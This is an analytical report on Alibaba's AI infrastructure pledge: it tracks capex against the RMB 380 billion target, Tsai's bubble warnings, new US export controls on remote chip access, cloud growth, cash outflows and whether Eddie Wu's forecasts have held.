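Tsai also talked about AI elsewhere that month and the next, with a different emphasis from Wu's. On 13 February, a week before the call, he told a summit in Dubai that the AI race was "not about who has the smartest kids", according to Alizila's *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership* (2025). He favoured specialised models that are useful and cheap to run. Wu's case for AGI was that smarter general models create new uses. The two views are compatible if companies adapt a strong general model to particular industries, which Wu told analysts would be a large market. Still, someone who had heard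 only Tsai would not have expected Alibaba to make AGI its first goal on the call.

On 12 March, at a conference in Singapore, Tsai defended the pledge as necessary to meet China's growing demand. He also said that nobody could define AGI before understanding the limits of human intelligence, according to Alibaba (2025). That is hard to reconcile with Wu's 80% standard, which requires some measure of what people can do. Tsai estimated that if AI improved a fifth of the world's labour, the market would be worth $10 trillion. This implies total pay of about $50 trillion, close to Wu's figure of half of world GDP. The estimate again treats the value of work as money that AI companies could collect.

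Tsai also said that Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs "gave us the confidence to put our earnings back into CAPEX", according to NBC Bay Area's *People ‘underestimate' the importance of Chinese President Xi's entrepreneur meeting*. This is the most direct evidence that the meeting influenced the pledge. But Tsai had an obvious interest in crediting the president, and Alibaba's quarterly capex had already quadrupled in the year before the meeting.

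On 25 March, Tsai told an HSBC summit in Hong Kong that he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble" in data centres. He worried about developers building "on spec", without customers, and about funds raising money for projects before anyone had agreed to use them. He was "astounded" by American plans such as Stargate, on which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle said they would spend $500 billion, and did not think such sums were "entirely necessary". He added that the warning did not reduce his excitement about AI (Meyer, 2025, *Alibaba’s chair issues ‘bubble’ warning about U.S. AI investments*). Tsai also said that Alibaba would "reboot and rehire" after 12 quarters of falling staff numbers (Wu and Li, *Alibaba says to restart hiring, sees signs of start of AI bubble*).

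This may contradict the pledge, depending on which of his two complaints one applies. Alibaba was not building on spec in the sense he described, because it already ran a large cloud business and its own shopping, mapping and office software would use part of the new capacity. A developer who builds a data centre before looking for a tenant takes a much bigger risk.

Tsai's other complaint, that Americans were "investing ahead of the demand that they are seeing today", applies to Alibaba as well. Eddie Wu's best reply was that inference made up 60% to 70% of new demand. But that share doesn't measure the size of the demand, so it cannot show that Alibaba needed RMB 380 billion of infrastructure. Wu did say that demand was growing much faster than Alibaba had expected. He also expected customers to take up the new capacity quickly, which is a forecast of the kind Tsai criticised. In the December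 quarter, cloud revenue grew by 13% while spending on property and equipment more than quadrupled.

According to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, TD Cowen reported the day after Tsai's speech that Microsoft had given up more leases, and that Google had taken over capacity abroad and Meta in the United States. Other companies therefore still wanted data-centre space. If Tsai was right about a glut, Alibaba might rent space more cheaply, but it would also have to sell computing power at lower prices just as its own new data centres opened.

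## What Alibaba has spent and how Wu's forecasts have fared

Alibaba's deadline for investing the RMB 380 billion it pledged falls between December 2027 and March 2028. The closest public measure of its progress is group capex, which also includes some spending outside cloud and AI infrastructure. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, put group capex at more than RMB 244 billion for the six quarters from April 2025 to September 2026, which is about 64% of the pledged amount in half the time.

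| Period | Group capex (RMB billion) | Running total | Even pace from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about 38.7 | 38.7 | 31.7 |
| July to September 2025 | 31.5 | 70.2 | 63.3 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 (two quarters) | about 55.5 | 125.7 | 126.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 67.8 | 193.5 | 158.3 |
| July to September 2026 | 50.5 | 244 | 190.0 |

The figure for June 2025 is calculated from the 75% rise a year later reported in TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). The figure for the two winter quarters is 王's total minus the other figures.

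Until March 2026, Alibaba was spending at almost exactly the pace needed to spread RMB 380 billion evenly over three years. Its lead of about RMB 54 billion comes entirely from the next two quarters. Alibaba would still be ahead if the three years began in January 2025. An even pace would then have reached RMB 222 billion by September 2026, and Alibaba had spent more than that even without counting the first three months. Measured from April 2025, it would be behind only if more than a fifth of group capex was unrelated to cloud or AI. At the rate of the September 2026 quarter, its spending would pass RMB 380 billion in the spring of 2027.

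Alibaba's capital expenditure in the September 2026 quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the increase to faster expansion, higher prices for chip components, more general-purpose processors for AI agents, and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Because component prices rose, some of the additional spending did not add computing capacity.

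### How the plan changed

In September 2025, in the speech that made ASI the company's final goal, Wu said Alibaba might need to spend more than RMB 380 billion. He repeated this on the November 2025 earnings call. According to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Alibaba said on the call that its investment could not keep up with demand and that AI resources would be scarce for another two to three years. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Wu also dismissed fears of an AI bubble, eight months after Tsai had warned of one in data centres.

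王 wrote in November 2026 that Alibaba had since raised its budget and would spend far more than RMB 380 billion over the next three to five years. 王 gave no new figure and cited no announcement, so RMB 380 billion remains the only total against which the company's spending can be judged.

In September 2026 Alibaba said it also aimed for more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, as reported in China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Rising chip prices can help a company reach a spending target in yuan but not a capacity target in gigawatts, although the computing it gets from each watt still depends on the chips.

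Two months later, on the earnings call of 19 November 2026, Wu said he might have to lower that target. He said policies on computing power had changed greatly in every region and capital spending might also fall somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He called this a preliminary assessment and gave no new numbers. Alibaba's shares rose by more than 3% before the New York market opened but closed 1.26% lower.

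### The rule behind the November warning

Wu said the latest export controls on computing equipment were to blame. He almost certainly meant mainly a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on the day of the call. According to 王, the first analyst to ask a question mentioned the BIS announcement.

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

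Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add up the capacity of data centres they run as a linked system. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

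The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in several of these countries. The rule therefore threatens both the computing power that Alibaba rents abroad and its own expansion there.

### Wu's forecasts of February 2025

Cloud growth accelerated, as Wu had said it would, from 13% in the December 2024 quarter to 34% in September 2025, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025), then to 45% in June 2026 and 53% in September 2026. Alibaba's forecasts had become more cautious, however. Morningstar noted after the September 2025 quarter that the company was forecasting "high" growth and no longer "accelerating" growth.

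EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) explains that the segment has added Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, since 2025. The cloud business also sells computing power to Alibaba's own AI laboratory, but those sales do not explain the acceleration, because revenue from external customers grew 64%, faster than the segment's total. Alibaba also now publishes the figure that Wu would not give Keung in February 2025. AI-related products brought in RMB 17.9 billion in the September 2026 quarter, or 29% of the segment's revenue.

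Wu warned that the investment would reduce margins. So far the cloud margin has risen, from about 10% in the December 2024 quarter to 14.5%. The warning may still prove right, because Alibaba has only begun to depreciate the equipment it bought in 2026.

Wu forecast that spending would be roughly even from year to year, which held for a year and then failed. Capex from April 2025 to March 2026 was about RMB 126 billion, almost exactly a third of the pledge. Alibaba then spent RMB 118 billion in the next six months, so the second year would match the first only if it spent about RMB 8 billion in the following two quarters. Wu also predicted that quarterly figures would swing with deliveries, and they have.

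Wu also said that the three years would "likely be the single period" of the most concentrated investment. In November 2026 he expected the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Twelve to fifteen of those eighteen months fall within the original three years, so his earlier forecast was only slightly early. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reported instead that Alibaba was already "moving past" its heaviest investment. However, 钛媒体 gave the same dates as 饶, and Yicai's account is hard to reconcile with Wu's forecast that cash flow would not turn positive until the second half of 2028.

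Wu's clearest mistake was about chips. He had told Yu that policy changes "will not affect us" and that Alibaba would "certainly be able to implement our investment plan", according to StatementDog. In November 2026 he said the new controls would affect Alibaba's products and services the following year. Alibaba expected cloud growth of 30% to 45% that year, down from an earlier forecast of 50%, and a return to 50% or more in 2028. At the current size of the business, the difference is roughly RMB 12 billion to RMB 49 billion in annual revenue.

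The second half of Wu's answer has proved more accurate, since Alibaba is spending the RMB 380 billion ahead of schedule. His point about the cloud's flexible design also had some merit. Chinese companies had typically trained models on foreign chips and used domestic ones only for inference, but Alibaba is now training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Wu told investors that T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. T-Head's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to enter mass production in early 2027 with three times the computing performance of the current one.

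Supply is still the problem, because Wu's timetable implies that T-Head cannot fill the gap before 2028. The American rule may make filling it harder, because it also sets stricter conditions for chip factories to work for designers that the US government has not approved.

The forecast that customers would quickly take up new capacity looks right, although Alibaba has given little direct evidence. Wu said again in November 2026 that AI computing power was in short supply, but the company benefits from saying this, and a shortage can result from too few chips as well as from strong demand. Customers' behaviour is better evidence. External cloud revenue is growing quickly, and customers have been paying more in advance, which few would do if capacity were easy to find. Figures for how much of Alibaba's equipment is in use would show whether the forecast was right.

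### What the spending cost

In February 2025, Xu reported free cash flow of RMB 39.0 billion and told investors that healthy cash flow gave Alibaba the confidence to invest. In the September 2026 quarter, Alibaba had a free cash outflow of RMB 34.5 billion, up from RMB 21.8 billion a year earlier. The outflow was even larger in the June 2026 quarter, at roughly RMB 45 billion, based on TechNode's figure for operating cash flow and 饶's figure for capex.

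Alibaba attributed the deterioration mainly to cloud infrastructure, but its operations also generated much less cash, falling from RMB 70.9 billion in the December 2024 quarter to RMB 15.7 billion in the September 2026 quarter. The December quarter includes China's biggest shopping festival, which explains some of the difference. If Alibaba had kept capex in the September 2026 quarter to the pledged quarterly average of RMB 31.7 billion, it would still have had an outflow of about RMB 16 billion.

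Much of the weakness came from instant retail, the delivery of meals and groceries within about an hour. On its earnings call for the June 2025 quarter, Alibaba described AI and consumption as two historic opportunities and said it had the resources to invest heavily in both, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba then spent more than RMB 30 billion in one quarter on a food delivery price war. By September 2026 it had cut that to about RMB 10 billion.

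The segment that contains Alibaba's AI models and apps had an adjusted loss of RMB 10.5 billion in the September 2026 quarter, three times the loss a year earlier, on revenue of RMB 4.4 billion, up 51%. Alibaba blamed the loss on investment in AI and the cost of inference for the Qwen app. People use the app largely for free, so each new user adds computing costs before adding much revenue. The cloud segment made a profit of RMB 8.8 billion, so the two segments together lost about RMB 1.7 billion. Some of the cloud profit came from selling computing power to the AI segment.

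Alibaba's flagship model is now Qwen4-Max. The company has not released the model's weights, and says it beats versions of Anthropic's Claude and Moonshot's Kimi in coding tests. 饶 dates its release to September 2026, while EconoTimes reported the start of preview access on 12 November, so Alibaba probably announced it in September and opened it to customers two months later.

Investors have reacted less favorably than in February 2025. Alibaba's shares fell 7.16% after its results for the December 2025 quarter missed forecasts, according to Momentum Asia. Adjusted profit for the June 2026 quarter was also below estimates, which Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) attributed to heavy capital expenditure. Net profit then more than tripled in the September quarter, to RMB 64.5 billion, mainly because Alibaba's investments in other companies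 had gained value. Without such gains and other one-off items, profit was RMB 19.9 billion, about 25% below forecasts.

In August 2026 Alibaba raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion, or RMB 69 billion) by selling new shares, and said it would put all of it into AI, mostly infrastructure. The sum would cover most of the cash that flowed out between April and September. Alibaba had spent about the same amount buying back its own shares in the six months to September 2024. Shareholders who had expected buybacks to continue alongside AI investment were now helping to fund that investment.

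### Wu's case for continuing

Wu defends the spending by arguing that a cloud company has to buy equipment before it can earn anything from it. He expects AI computing investments to pay for themselves within three years, according to 饶.

Alibaba's results allow a rough check. To recover the RMB 126 billion of capex from the year to March 2026 within three years, Alibaba would need about RMB 42 billion a year in cash. The cloud segment's adjusted profit was RMB 4.8 billion higher in the September 2026 quarter than a year earlier, or about RMB 19 billion over a full year at that rate. Depreciation has to be added back to that profit because it uses no cash. Assuming Alibaba depreciates the equipment over five years, this adds about RMB 25 billion a year, for a total of about RMB 44 billion, slightly more than the RMB 42 billion needed.

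Wu's claim is therefore plausible, but the calculation favors him because part of the higher profit came from equipment Alibaba bought after March 2026 and from the AI laboratory's payments to the cloud business. The calculation also assumes that Alibaba can still earn as much from three-year-old chips as from new ones, even though newer chips keep lowering the price of computing.

Wu expects positive cash flow in the second half of 2028, once T-Head's production has grown. He argues that replacing outside suppliers' chips with T-Head's will also raise margins considerably. Xu promised only to reach positive free cash flow "as early as possible". If the outflow continued at the September 2026 quarter's rate until June 2028, Alibaba would use up about another RMB 240 billion, roughly three and a half times what it raised in August. Smaller losses in instant retail would reduce the outflow,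 and T-Head's planned stock-market listing could bring in new money, but Wu expects investment to peak during the same period.

Alibaba has kept its target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue by 2030, and Wu still expects a margin of at least 20%. The segment's revenue in the September 2026 quarter equals about $36 billion a year, so it would have to grow by roughly 30% a year to reach the target. The required rate is somewhat higher because the target counts only external customers. Wu's reduced forecast for the next year would still keep the target within reach if T-Head delivers the chips on time.
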